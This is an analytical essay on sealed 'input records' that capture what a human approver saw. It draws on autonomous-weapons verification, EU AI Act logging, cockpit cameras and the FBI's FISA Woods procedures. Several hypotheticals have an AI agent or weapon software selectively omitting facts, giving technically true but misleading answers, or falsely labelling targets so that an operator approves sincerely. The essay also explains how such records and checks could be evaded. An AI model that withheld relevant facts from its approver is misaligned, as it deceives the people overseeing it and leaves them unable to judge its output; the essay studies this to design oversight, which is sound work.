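To decide whether an approver ignored a warning, an investigator has to know whether the warning reached her. After the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, nobody could replay what the crew had told the captain. At Bybit, the altered code survived only because browsers and a web archive happened to keep copies. An organisation could plan to keep an input record of what the approver saw and heard.

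### The entries in the record

The table shows a possible record for the invented request to shut down line 4.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Action | Open the switches at both ends of line 4, between 14.30 and 15.00 today |
| Screen | Images of the two pages the official opened, showing a peak of 104 °C and a photograph of a fire |
| Source data and origin | Sensor L4-17 read 104 °C at 14.10 and 80 °C at 14.25 |
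| Retrieved but not shown | The 14.25 reading, and the load on line 5, which was 96% of its limit |
| Options dropped | Keep line 4 running at a lower load |
| Software | Versions of the display program and the AI model, with the model's instructions and output |
| Questions asked | "Is line 5 in service?" Answer: "Yes" |
| Timing and decision | Opened at 14.26.10, approved at 14.27.00 |

An investigator who compared the screen images with the next three entries would find that the request left out the cooling, the state of line 5 and a milder option. The answer about line 5 was true, but it hid the fact that the line had almost no spare capacity.

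The record must contain the exact data that the official's key signed, because a description of the action would not expose a substitution. It must also contain an image of her screen, because a macro or a missing font can make a saved file look different when it is reopened. The image should show how far she scrolled. If someone briefed her by phone, the record must include the audio too, as the Vincennes case showed.

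The list of material retrieved but not shown to the approver is the most useful entry for detecting selection. When an AI agent prepares the case, the software that runs it can log every file the agent opens and every query it sends, but not files the agent never looked for. Options the agent dropped are harder to capture, because it may discard one without writing it down. The company could tell the agent to list the alternatives it considered, but saved drafts are better evidence because the list would be the agent's own account.

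The record needs to include both software version numbers and the text any language model wrote. Version numbers let investigators rerun the software, but a language model may answer the same question differently the next time, and its supplier may withdraw the model.

A log of how long each decision took can show whether a careful review was possible, even if investigators know nothing else about the decisions. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites a Guardian report about Maven, an American military system that uses AI to propose targets. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, with each person making one every 72 seconds, which implies about 20 people.

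The recorder should be separate from the information supplier, as it was in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Otherwise, the supplier could leave the same things out of both the request and the record.

### Sealing the record with one hash

The company can tie all eight entries to the approval in four steps. The hashes here are invented and shorter than real ones, which usually have 64 characters.

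1. The recorder adds a long random number to each of the first seven entries and hashes each one. It then joins the seven hashes and hashes the result, which gives 7c2e.
2. The official's device signs the order and 7c2e together, so her signature covers both this action and these inputs.
3. The recorder hashes the eighth entry, her signature and 7c2e together, which gives b91d.
4. It sends b91d and a serial number to an outside body, such as the energy regulator, which notes when they arrived.

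Suppose the shutdown overloads line 5 and causes a blackout. A month later, a manager deletes the load on line 5 from the fourth entry. This changes that entry's hash, and the hash for the first seven entries becomes 0d93 instead of 7c2e. The official's signature no longer matches the record, and the final hash no longer matches the regulator's b91d. Even if the official agreed to sign the altered version, its final hash would still differ from the original one the regulator holds.

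The regulator can provide this protection without seeing the record. If it later asks for proof of what was on the screen, the company can hand over the images and only the hashes of the other entries. Without the random numbers, someone with the hash of a short entry, such as a single temperature, could hash every plausible value until one matched.

The serial numbers reveal gaps, so a regulator that receives records 212 and 214 can ask for 213. The recorder should seal refusals as well as approvals, because a supplier might reword a rejected request and resubmit it until the official agrees. These measures don't show that the entries were correct when the recorder sealed them.

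### Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for weapons

The most detailed plan for such a record comes from arms control. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wanted a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The treaty would still allow armed drones and other weapons that a person controls remotely. But the same drone could operate either way, and switching it from remote control to autonomous attack might only require a software change.

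Their solution is to have each state record every attack by a remotely controlled weapon. The record would contain:

- the video and other data that the console presented to the operator
- a separate video showing the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console
- the commands that the console received
- codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps stored in physical keys without which the weapon would not work.

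The state would keep this record. A device attached to the console would store only a hash of the record and the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier". They call the device a "glass box", in contrast to a black box, because everyone would know how its hardware and software worked. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to check that the glass boxes were working and copy the identifiers.

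A second glass box on the weapon would detect when the weapon fired and store the time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console would send its identifier to the weapon, and the second box would save it.

Suppose the console logs a command at 14:03:07 and the weapon logs a shot at 14:03:09. That order is consistent with a human command. If the weapon had fired at 14:03:05, the command could not have caused the shot. The identifier stored on the weapon would also show that it was in contact with this console around the time of the attack, so a state could not easily pair the shot with an operator at an unconnected console.

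To check an attack later, the treaty organisation would ask the state for the original record, hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. In the 2013 version, it would do this when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that it could also choose attacks at random.

Random checks would make cheating riskier even when nobody suspected it. Suppose a state carries out 10,000 remote attacks in a year, and in 50 of them the weapon chose the target alone. If the records of those 50 would fail an examination, checking 200 attacks at random gives about a 63% chance of finding at least one.

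### Why the check comes after the attack

Altmann considers two earlier times for inspection. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software before anyone used it, but armed forces would find this far too intrusive, and a state could load different software as soon as the inspectors left. Or they could monitor attacks as they happened, but this might interfere with military operations and would give enemies a way to obtain useful information. A later check avoids these problems. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the data would no longer affect the fighting.

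Until then, the videos would stay secret because nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash. Gubrud and Altmann say that even a leak of the organisation's whole database would reveal only "strings of gibberish". But the database also stores times with the hashes, and a list of times for each console would show how often a state attacked and when its operators were busiest. The risk is small if inspectors collect the list every few months, but it grows if they download it more often over a network, as Altmann suggests they might.

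Altmann thinks the technical burden would be slight and the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, he says, and would need to add only the hashing, the glass boxes and a way to read them. He also suggests that states could use such records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

### Enough information to decide

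A record could show that an operator watched a screen and pressed a button, even if the screen did not show enough to justify the attack. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann separately require the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh the military benefit against the harm to civilians, and follow the other laws of war. She must be able to do so "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". If she can't, she must hold fire. The operator must also refuse to use a weapon that does not give him firm control over what it attacks.

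They add that the treaty could require the operator to take an unmistakable action to start an attack, and another to select the target when there is any doubt about which one he means. It could also forbid control through a brain-computer interface, where it would be hard to say what counted as a decision.

The demand is a sensible safeguard against approvals in which a person simply accepts a label such as "enemy vehicle". Taken literally, though, it would rule out radar displays and compressed video, which are both products of preprocessing, and a commander could hardly use a drone's sensors without them. On the Vincennes, the computer's processed altitude was correct and the human reports were wrong, so a captain who distrusted all machine processing would have lost his best evidence. A more workable version would require the commander to have grounds for the attack besides the machine's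 classification of the target.

In a 2024 article, Altmann asks for "meaningful control by a responsible and accountable human" but does not repeat the demand about machine assessment. The record would still help the treaty organisation apply the standard of meaningful control, because inspectors could see what was on the screen and judge whether anyone could have used it to tell a soldier from a civilian.

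Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that remote operators perceive a weapon only through the interface. A record of their inputs could therefore be fairly complete. The captain of the Vincennes, by contrast, relied on people talking around him. Puscas also warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system's conclusions make the interface more complex and can weaken human control. A record would have to include those explanations, since they help persuade the operator.

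### Weak points and alternatives

Altmann says researchers still need to study how states might cheat. The scheme makes it harder to invent an operator because the console hashes the record at the time of the attack, so a state would need convincing video ready at once. That was a stronger safeguard in 2013 than it is now that software can generate realistic video.

The 2013 plan is also difficult to apply to small, cheap drones, because it requires states to register every remotely controlled weapon and let inspectors examine its glass box. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and many are expendable. For weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, Altmann proposes sending their data to the control station and calculating both hashes there. This is practical, but it removes the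 second glass box, the only part of the scheme that records the shot away from the console.

Kallenborn also favours checking after the event, though he does not discuss Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. His method relies on what other people can observe. A drone that reacts faster than a human could, or a large swarm that adapts to events, has probably acted without an operator for each drone. Investigators can also examine crashed drones. One that cannot receive remote commands almost certainly acted alone, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so he does not expect this to work every time.

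Forensic evidence has the great advantage of not requiring the suspected state's cooperation. It can show what a weapon was able to do but little about what an operator saw, so it would work well alongside records of the operator's inputs. Altmann suggests that suspiciously fast reactions, or more independent groups of drones than a state could plausibly have operators for, could prompt a request for those records.

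Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, thinks inspectors could check some software in advance. They would examine only the part that fires the weapon and trace where its commands come from, treating the rest as secret and assuming that AI might control it. If a firing command could come from the secret part, the weapon would fail the inspection. A hash of the approved code would help later inspectors detect changes. This answers part of Altmann's objection about intrusiveness, but the inspection would show only that a human has to send the command, not what the human knew.

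Mittelsteadt assumes that a determined state could deceive most methods of verification. He quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, whose standard was to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme does not meet that standard in a short war, because the records might arrive months after the fighting had ended. The scheme is better suited to discouraging violations and establishing blame. Gubrud and Altmann accept that weapons of strategic importance may need stronger measures.

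Küsters and Conradie point out that an enemy can feed false data to a weapon's sensors, or tamper with its AI's training data, while a person continues to approve every target. They argue that human approval then exists in form but not in substance. They want audit trails and third-party checks, and they suggest that a treaty could restrict weapons for which nobody can reconstruct how a human decision led to the attack. Such a rule is easier to test than a general definition of autonomy, because an inspector can ask for the trail and see whether it exists. However, the trail would show a false sensor reading just as the operator saw it.

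### Autonomous-weapons talks at the end of 2026

States have not yet agreed to anything like this scheme. They discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, set out draft elements of an agreement in its *Rolling text* (2025). Under the draft, states should provide understandable interfaces, train operators and reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. The draft does not require states to keep a record of what an operator saw, or create an outside body to check one. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says some participants complained that earlier wording on traceability had disappeared.

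The draft also covers only weapons that identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It therefore doesn't cover a drone whose operator genuinely approves each target, even if the operator has poor information. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would focus on weapons that need human approval, because a state that relies on such approval would have to prove that it was given.

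According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. By then, the chair of one of the convention's committees had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028.

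Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November conference in Geneva gave the expert group two more years to work out an "international instrument" and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules and lists Israel among the opponents.

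The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes that willing states negotiate separately and decide by vote, as they did for the ban on cluster munitions. They could then adopt strict rules on records sooner, but their treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers.

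### Cameras in the cockpit

Arguments about recording people at work go back further in aviation. Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for sound, but neither directly shows what a pilot's displays looked like or whose hand moved a control. In April 2000, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require crash-protected cameras. They would keep at least two hours of colour images of the whole cockpit, showing actions such as changing a display. EgyptAir Flight 990 had crashed six months earlier, and American and Egyptian investigators later disagreed about whether a pilot's actions or a mechanical fault had caused its dive.

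The NTSB renewed its request in 2015 and again after Atlas Air Flight 3591 crashed in Texas in 2019. The flight data showed that the aircraft had switched into the mode for abandoning a landing. Investigators had to infer that the first officer had probably triggered the switch by accident, which a camera might have shown.

Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States, have opposed cockpit cameras for decades. They argue that footage could leak, that airlines could use it to discipline crews, and that it can mislead investigators about why someone acted. They would rather spend the money on recording more flight data. The fear of leaks is reasonable, because broadcasters have aired the voices of crews in their last minutes. American law forbids the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice or video recordings, but a copy can still leak from another source.

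As a partial compromise, international standards allow cockpit cameras to leave the pilots' heads and shoulders out of view. That would suit an input record, where the displays and controls matter more than anyone's face. The unions' concern about discipline is harder to meet, since one purpose of an input record is to help decide who was at fault. A company could keep the images sealed and open them only after a serious incident, similar to how Gubrud and Altmann would leave the full record with the state until someone had a reason to ask for it.

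The FAA has not accepted the NTSB's case for cockpit video. A 2024 law required new airliners to keep 25 hours of cockpit audio instead of two, but did not require video. In 2025, when American airlines still did not have to install cockpit video, the head of the airline association IATA said after an Air India crash that there was a strong argument for it.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The EU has gone further with AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used to hire staff or keep the electricity supply safe. Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. A system's supplier and the organisation using it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

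The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a police database. The log must contain at least:

- when each use began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for each search that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

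This is closer to an input record than the general rule is, but it is still incomplete. The minimum contents would show an investigator which face the software matched and who confirmed the match, but not how the two photographs appeared on the verifiers' screens, how long each person looked, or whether the software had also offered a better match. The Act also does not require anyone to lodge a hash with an outside body, so the organisation that made a mistake may also keep the evidence. If a regulator waited the year that Altmann has in mind, a log kept for the six-month minimum could already have been deleted.

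The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

### Showing where the data came from

A log can preserve a temperature without showing where it came from. To show the source, the sensor on line 4 could use its own private key to sign each reading, along with the time and a serial number. Downstream software could not then change 80 to 104 without invalidating the signature. If the readings were numbered consecutively, an investigator could spot a missing one from a gap in the numbers. An old reading could not be replayed as current because it would carry its original time.

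Data has to be signed before an attacker can reach it. At Natanz, controllers that signed the readings in their memory would have signed Stuxnet's false ones. A sensor that signed its own output would have defeated the loop of recorded readings, but might not have helped against the recalibration that Langner suspects, because a badly calibrated sensor would still sign its wrong readings.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard called C2PA that applies the same approach to photographs and documents. A camera or editing program that follows it attaches a signed statement of how it made or changed a file, with a hash that ties the statement to that file. If the photograph of the fire in the line 4 request carried such a statement, the official could check which camera took it and when, and whether anyone had edited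 it. The standard is not meant to establish that the content is true, and a signed photograph of a real fire could still have been taken at another line ten years earlier.

Even the statement of origin depends on the device that signs it. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure function of a Nikon camera to make it sign an image it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. An attacker who cannot exploit a flaw in the camera or steal its key can still change what is in front of the lens. Similarly, if somebody held a heat gun to the sensor on line 4, the sensor would report 104 °C, and every signature from the sensor to the official's screen would be valid.

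## What can a record of inputs prove, and where does it fail?

In the heat-gun case, a perfect input record would prove that the official saw a reading of 104 °C and that it came from the sensor on line 4. The record would protect her from the charge that she ignored a normal temperature, but it would not show how hot the line was.

### Records and the four kinds of error

A record might reveal an error afterwards or deter someone from causing it. It otherwise does little to prevent errors, because nobody can stop a shutdown by reading the record a month later. The table assumes that an independent recorder kept everything the approver saw and heard, along with the data behind it.

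| Case | Prevent the error? | Reveal it afterwards? | Deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit (substitution) | Only if software compared the screen with the signed data before execution | Yes | Hardly, since the thieves were out of reach |
| Stuxnet (falsification) | No | Not from the readings alone, though their repetition could raise suspicion | Perhaps slightly, since the attackers wanted to stay hidden |
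| An AI summary that leaves out line 5 (selection) | No, unless someone checks the omitted files first | Yes, if the recorder logged every file the AI opened | Not directly, but it could push the developer to fix the fault |
| USS Vincennes (misreading) | No, there was too little time | Largely, with audio of the crew's reports | No, because nobody was lying |

Substitution is the easiest error to find because the record contains both what the screen showed and the signed data. Even someone who knows nothing about power lines could see that "line 4" and "line 7" differ.

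When someone falsifies an input, the record contains the false statement but not the true one, though it still shows who supplied the statement and when. A contractor who reported 104 °C cannot later claim that he reported 65 °C, so lying becomes riskier if someone occasionally measures the line.

When the problem is selective disclosure, a contractor who knows that the regulator reads the list of material retrieved but not shown has a reason to mention that the line has cooled. But he could also skip the second reading, so that he has nothing to list.

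Nobody can deter an honest misreading, although the prospect of a review might make people more careful. In these cases, a record is mainly useful for learning what went wrong. The Navy could have learned from a recording of the voice channels on the Vincennes whether the crew mistook distances for altitudes, and therefore whether to change the displays or the way operators speak.

### What makes a record useful

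These benefits depend on four conditions:

- Someone other than the information supplier captures the record.
- The record is complete enough to include spoken advice, rejected options and material that the approver never saw.
- The reviewer has better information than the approver had. A reviewer who sees only the same screen will usually find the decision reasonable.
- The review comes soon enough to stop the action, correct the next one or preserve other evidence.

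A hash provides none of these. If the line is at 65 °C but the recorder receives "104 °C", the hash will match the false entry as long as nobody changes it, just as it would match a true one.

The hash check also fails if someone corrects the false entry. An honest engineer who replaced 104 with 65 would appear to have tampered with the record, so she has to leave the old entry in place and add the correction as a new one. Readers should therefore take "verified" to mean "unchanged since the recorder sealed it".

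### The FBI's Woods procedures

For more than twenty years, the FBI has tried to keep on file the evidence supporting what it tells an approver. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, it needs an order from a special court to wiretap or search someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent. The FBI supplies the information, and the judge who approves the order hears only the government's side. Unlike Jerome Franks, who challenged the facts behind his search warrant, targets have generally had no chance to challenge the facts later.

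In November 2000, the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods procedures, which are meant to make applications "scrupulously accurate". DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), by the Justice Department's inspector general's office, describes the main steps:

1. The agent on the case collects a document to support every factual statement in the application. These documents form the Woods File.
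2. If the application relies on an informant, someone who knows that informant's record confirms the description of how reliable he is.
3. The agent and a supervisor sign a form saying that they have checked each statement against the file.
4. An official at headquarters verifies, under penalty of perjury, any facts that only headquarters can check.
5. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days. To renew it, the agent must check the old facts again as well as the new ones.

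The application preserves what the judge read, and the Woods File preserves the evidence for the application's claims. Together they come close to an input record, but the FBI keeps the file, and the procedures do not test whether the application left anything out.

Judges question what they receive. In 2025 the court granted 157 of 257 proposed applications unchanged, modified 82, and denied 15 in part and three in full, according to the Department of Justice. But a judge can't easily ask about a fact she has no reason to suspect exists.

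### The Carter Page applications

In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. His staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses for a wider review of the investigation behind the applications. Horowitz told the Senate that the first application contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last renewal (Horowitz, 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

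Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* reproduces the Inspector General's list of the first seven errors and omissions. Five were mainly omissions. For example, another government agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. One of those dealings overlapped with facts in the FBI's application, which did not mention that he had reported it. The application also quoted remarks by Page that fitted the FBI's theory and left out his denials.

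Checking each stated fact would not have exposed these omissions. A supervisor could have matched every sentence about Page's Russian contacts to a genuine document and signed the form in good faith. She would have had to look beyond the documents supporting the application to discover that Page had reported a contact.

The Woods File, which was meant to support the application's statements, contained evidence of another error. The application said the FBI believed that Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports were central to the case, had not given certain information directly to the press. The FBI based this on his statement that he shared his election research only with the FBI and his client. A document in the file showed that he had also given it to the State Department. The people who signed the form either missed the document or did not see why it mattered.

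The Justice Department later conceded that the last two of the four applications lacked probable cause, the legal standard for surveillance. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who helped prepare the applications or checked the facts, but he did not find their explanations satisfactory. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, deliberately altered an email about Page's relationship with the other agency by inserting the words "not a source", and pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement. Investigators could prove the falsification because the original email still existed.

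### The audits of 2020 and 2021

The inspector general's office then examined 29 applications from eight FBI field offices to see whether the Page case was exceptional. The auditors chose the applications by judgement, not at random, so the error rate they found cannot be projected onto all applications.

| Report | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Woods Files for the 29 applications | Four original files missing, and problems in all 25 of the others, averaging about 20 each |
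| September 2021 | The same applications, after the FBI and the department had reviewed them | 209 errors reported to the court, and another 209 facts without adequate support in the file |
| September 2021 | The FBI's inventory of files for more than 7,000 applications | At least 183 files missing or incomplete |

The department judged that only four of the 209 errors were material, meaning that they could have influenced the finding of probable cause, and that none had undermined that finding. The FBI stressed that the first 14 applications it reviewed contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it had flagged 64, or 2.4%. An article in Lawfare likewise described the findings as mostly technical mistakes that had not affected any surveillance decision.

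The inspector general's office objected to the FBI's emphasis on misspellings and slightly wrong dates, but it did not decide which errors were material, so it did not contradict the department on that point. Of the 205 errors the department called immaterial, 80 were typing errors or wrong dates. The other 125 included statements that differed from the source document, statements with no supporting document and information credited to the wrong source. One application said that a target had returned from a country of particular concern to counterintelligence agents, but the source document named a country on another continent. The rest of that application may have justified surveillance anyway, but outsiders cannot check because it is secret.

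The department has the better argument about these 209 errors as a group, because most of them probably changed nothing. But that does not show that the applications were fair, because the auditors compared stated facts with the Woods Files and did not look for relevant facts that the applications had omitted. Even so, two of the four material errors the department acknowledged were omissions. One application reported that a target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that he had said so to provoke the police.

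The two sets of findings therefore measure different things. Investigators who searched widely found 17 significant problems in the four Page applications, while a check that started from the Woods Files led to the discovery of four material errors in 29 applications. The audits don't show whether the Page applications were unusually bad or the narrower check missed similar omissions elsewhere.

### Reviews with advance notice and rebuilt files

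The FBI and the department already had accuracy reviews, but these were easier to pass. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) explains that field offices learned in advance which application a reviewer would examine and could gather supporting documents then. Such a review tests whether evidence exists at the time of the review, not whether anyone consulted it before going to the judge.

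Even with notice, the reviews found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. No report called any of them material. But the department's lawyers are supposed to make that judgement, and the FBI had not asked them about the roughly 250 problems its own reviewers had found.

A sealed log would also have helped expose problems in the FBI's record-keeping. Some agents used one Woods File for a series of renewals and removed documents that the latest application no longer needed. When the FBI had to account for its files in 2020, field offices rebuilt missing or incomplete ones. The department then told the court that the FBI had accounted for all the files, but didn't say how many the offices had rebuilt. If the FBI had lodged a numbered hash of each file with the court at the time of the application, missing files would have shown up as gaps and rebuilt ones would not have matched their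 hashes.

That would have solved a smaller problem than the errors. DOJ OIG also found that a signature was usually the only sign of a supervisor's review. A sealed copy of the form would have proved that the supervisor signed it before the judge saw the application, but not that the supervisor had read the file.

All these reviews also came too late to help the people under surveillance. The orders in the 29 cases had expired before the auditors arrived, and the FBI had stopped monitoring Page more than two years before Horowitz's report.

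### Reforms and their results

After the Page report, the FBI revised its forms to make agents tell the department's lawyers about information that might cast doubt on the case. Judge James Boasberg of the surveillance court doubted that telling agents to "err on the side of disclosure" would change much. In May 2020, department lawyers began searching a sample of applications for important omissions. The department also planned to stop giving field offices advance notice of its regular accuracy reviews. Since July 2021, the agent who knows the case has usually sworn to the facts, instead of a headquarters official relying on that agent.

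The U.S. Congress' *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) added requirements that the facts be in a sworn statement and that the court keep transcripts of its hearings. Someone must also certify in a wiretap application that government lawyers know of anything that might reasonably call the application's accuracy into question. The certificate doesn't cover what the judge knows, so it helps only if the lawyers pass the information on.

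The law also requires the court to appoint a lawyer to look for weaknesses in applications that target Americans. This is the most promising change, because the lawyer does not work for the FBI. But the lawyer reviews the application, and the provision does not itself give the lawyer access to the FBI's files, so a well-written application that omits something important could still pass.

Evidence of improvement is better for a related activity, the FBI's searches for information about Americans in communications collected under Section 702 of FISA. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. Searches that broke the rules increased from about 2016. Many resulted from "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard, according to DOJ OIG. From 2019, users had to record a justification, but the problems continued.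 After further reforms, an internal FBI audit found that 96% of searches complied, which HSToday reports as a 14% improvement on the first audit. DOJ OIG (2025) confirmed that the number of improper searches had fallen substantially.

Record-keeping does not explain all of the improvement. The FBI also changed its training and approval rules at about the same time. The number of search terms about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, according to The Independent (2025), which would have reduced mistakes even if agents had become no more careful. The figures suggest that a written justification works better when someone audits it and the rules make careless searches harder. The same article reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, closed an office that checked compliance with surveillance rules. The department and its inspector general still conduct reviews, but one fewer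 group now checks what agents write.

### When the state is the deceiver

The inspector general could read the FBI's files and interview its agents. An inspector checking whether another state keeps its promise of human control would have much less access, and that state might have arranged the deception itself.

Suppose a treaty requires a human to approve every drone attack, and a state lets its software choose the targets. The state could deceive its own operator beforehand instead of faking her approval afterwards. The software could pick a truck, add a false label saying "rocket launcher" to the video and show her only the frames in which the truck looks suspicious. She would approve the attack sincerely, and the record of her screen and hands would be authentic.

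The state could also keep more senior officials ignorant, so that their sincere statements support the story. In April 1961, after aircraft with Cuban markings bombed airfields in Cuba, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the UN that defecting Cuban pilots were responsible. He held up a photograph of a bomber that had landed in Miami. Nobody had told him that the CIA had organised the raid, painted the bomber and sent it to Miami as part of a cover story. Stevenson was vouching for a claim, not approving an attack, but a perfect record of his briefing would still have shown an honest official looking at a genuine photograph.

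Reporters undermined the story by noticing that the aircraft had a solid metal nose, while Cuba's own bombers of that type had clear plastic ones.

A state might refuse to disclose part of a record, saying it would reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. That may be true, so an inspector cannot treat every refusal as proof of wrongdoing. Some FBI evidence is likewise too secret to put in a Woods File, so a headquarters official verifies it instead. This is reasonable when an inspector general can question that official later, but a foreign inspector would have to trust an employee of the state under suspicion.

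### What a foreign inspector could still learn

Random requests raise the cost of this kind of deception. If the state does not know which records the inspector will ask for, it has to stage every false approval convincingly. In the earlier example of 50 violations among 10,000 attacks, checking 200 records gave about a 63% chance of finding at least one. That assumed the inspector would recognise any bad record she examined. If good staging means that she recognises only one in five, the chance falls to

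1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 18%

Here 0.02 is the share of attacks she checks. She would have to check 1,000 attacks instead of 200 to restore the original chance. Random selection therefore helps against a state that stages its inputs, but much less than it does against a state that has no operator.

The inspector should also count refusals. If a state withholds 5% of the records she requests at random, but 60% of those she requests because witnesses have reported something suspicious, secrecy alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The more suspicious attacks might still involve more secret sources, so this pattern would justify further questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

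The times in a record provide more evidence than the order of command and shot alone. For example, they can show that an operator who approved 40 attacks in ten minutes had an average of 15 seconds for each. The video also has to match the time of the attack. If its shadows point west but the clock says 16:00, somebody has probably used old footage or set the clock wrong. These checks would not expose a live video with a false label, because its timing would be correct.

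The best test of such a label is evidence that the state does not control. Altmann suggests collecting information from witnesses and searching the internet for signs of violations. Suppose the operator's screen showed a rocket launcher on an empty road, but a commercial satellite image from four minutes earlier shows a market, and a resident's video shows a delivery truck. The inspector could conclude that the operator had false or seriously incomplete information, but would not yet know whether the state had deceived its operator, an enemy had tampered with the data, or the software had made a mistake.

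Repeated cases would help separate these explanations. An innocent fault should sometimes cause the state to miss a real target as well as attack a false one, and the state should want to fix it. If the errors nearly always favour attacking and continue after the inspector has reported them, the state is at least tolerating them. An input record helps here because it commits the state to one account before the state knows what outside evidence will emerge. Without the record, the state could look at the satellite image first and then invent a story that fits.

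### The costs of recording

Reading records properly takes a long time. The 14 applications contained 2,651 factual statements, or about 190 each. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to compare each statement with its document, one application would take about 32 hours, not counting the search for omissions. DOJ OIG describes creating a Woods File as slow, bulky manual work that agents must fit around urgent investigations. Software can collect the documents and flag a date that doesn't match, but deciding whether an omitted fact matters requires someone who understands the case.

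A full record can compromise the privacy of both the approver and the people it mentions. It contains the approver's hesitations and private remarks, and it may also identify informants or describe innocent people whom the FBI considered monitoring. Even if only hashes leave the organisation, the original material still has to exist somewhere.

Secrecy protects some of these people, but it also delays correction. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the US government missed a legal deadline in September 2026 for declassifying a surveillance court opinion. The privacy group EPIC has sued for an opinion that it says describes "major compliance problems" with Section 702. Until the government releases such an opinion, outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems are or whether officials have fixed them.

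People may also change their behavior because they know it is being recorded. An agent who must disclose contrary information could list the one important doubt among forty trivial ones, so that nobody can accuse him of omitting it. An adviser who knows that the recorder logs every document he opens might avoid opening an inconvenient one, or give his real opinion in an unrecorded conversation. These risks are plausible but unmeasured, and they are a reason to judge suppliers of information by whether they drew attention to the important facts rather than by how much they disclosed.

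Deterrence justifies these burdens mainly where the supplier has something to lose. An FBI agent or a repair contractor can lose a job or a contract, so even a modest chance of a serious review should influence them, but it would have little effect on a foreign hacker. David Kris, whom the surveillance court appointed to assess the FBI's plans, argued for more discipline as a deterrent, and Boasberg barred staff facing disciplinary proceedings over their FISA work from drafting applications.

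Records have a broader use in learning, because an organisation can learn from honest mistakes as well as lies. The FBI, for example, turned the Page applications into a training case. But records have to be reviewed soon enough to help. The department's reports on trends in FISA errors appeared between eleven months and about two years after the period they covered, so agents could have repeated a mistake through several 90-day renewals before anyone pointed out the pattern.

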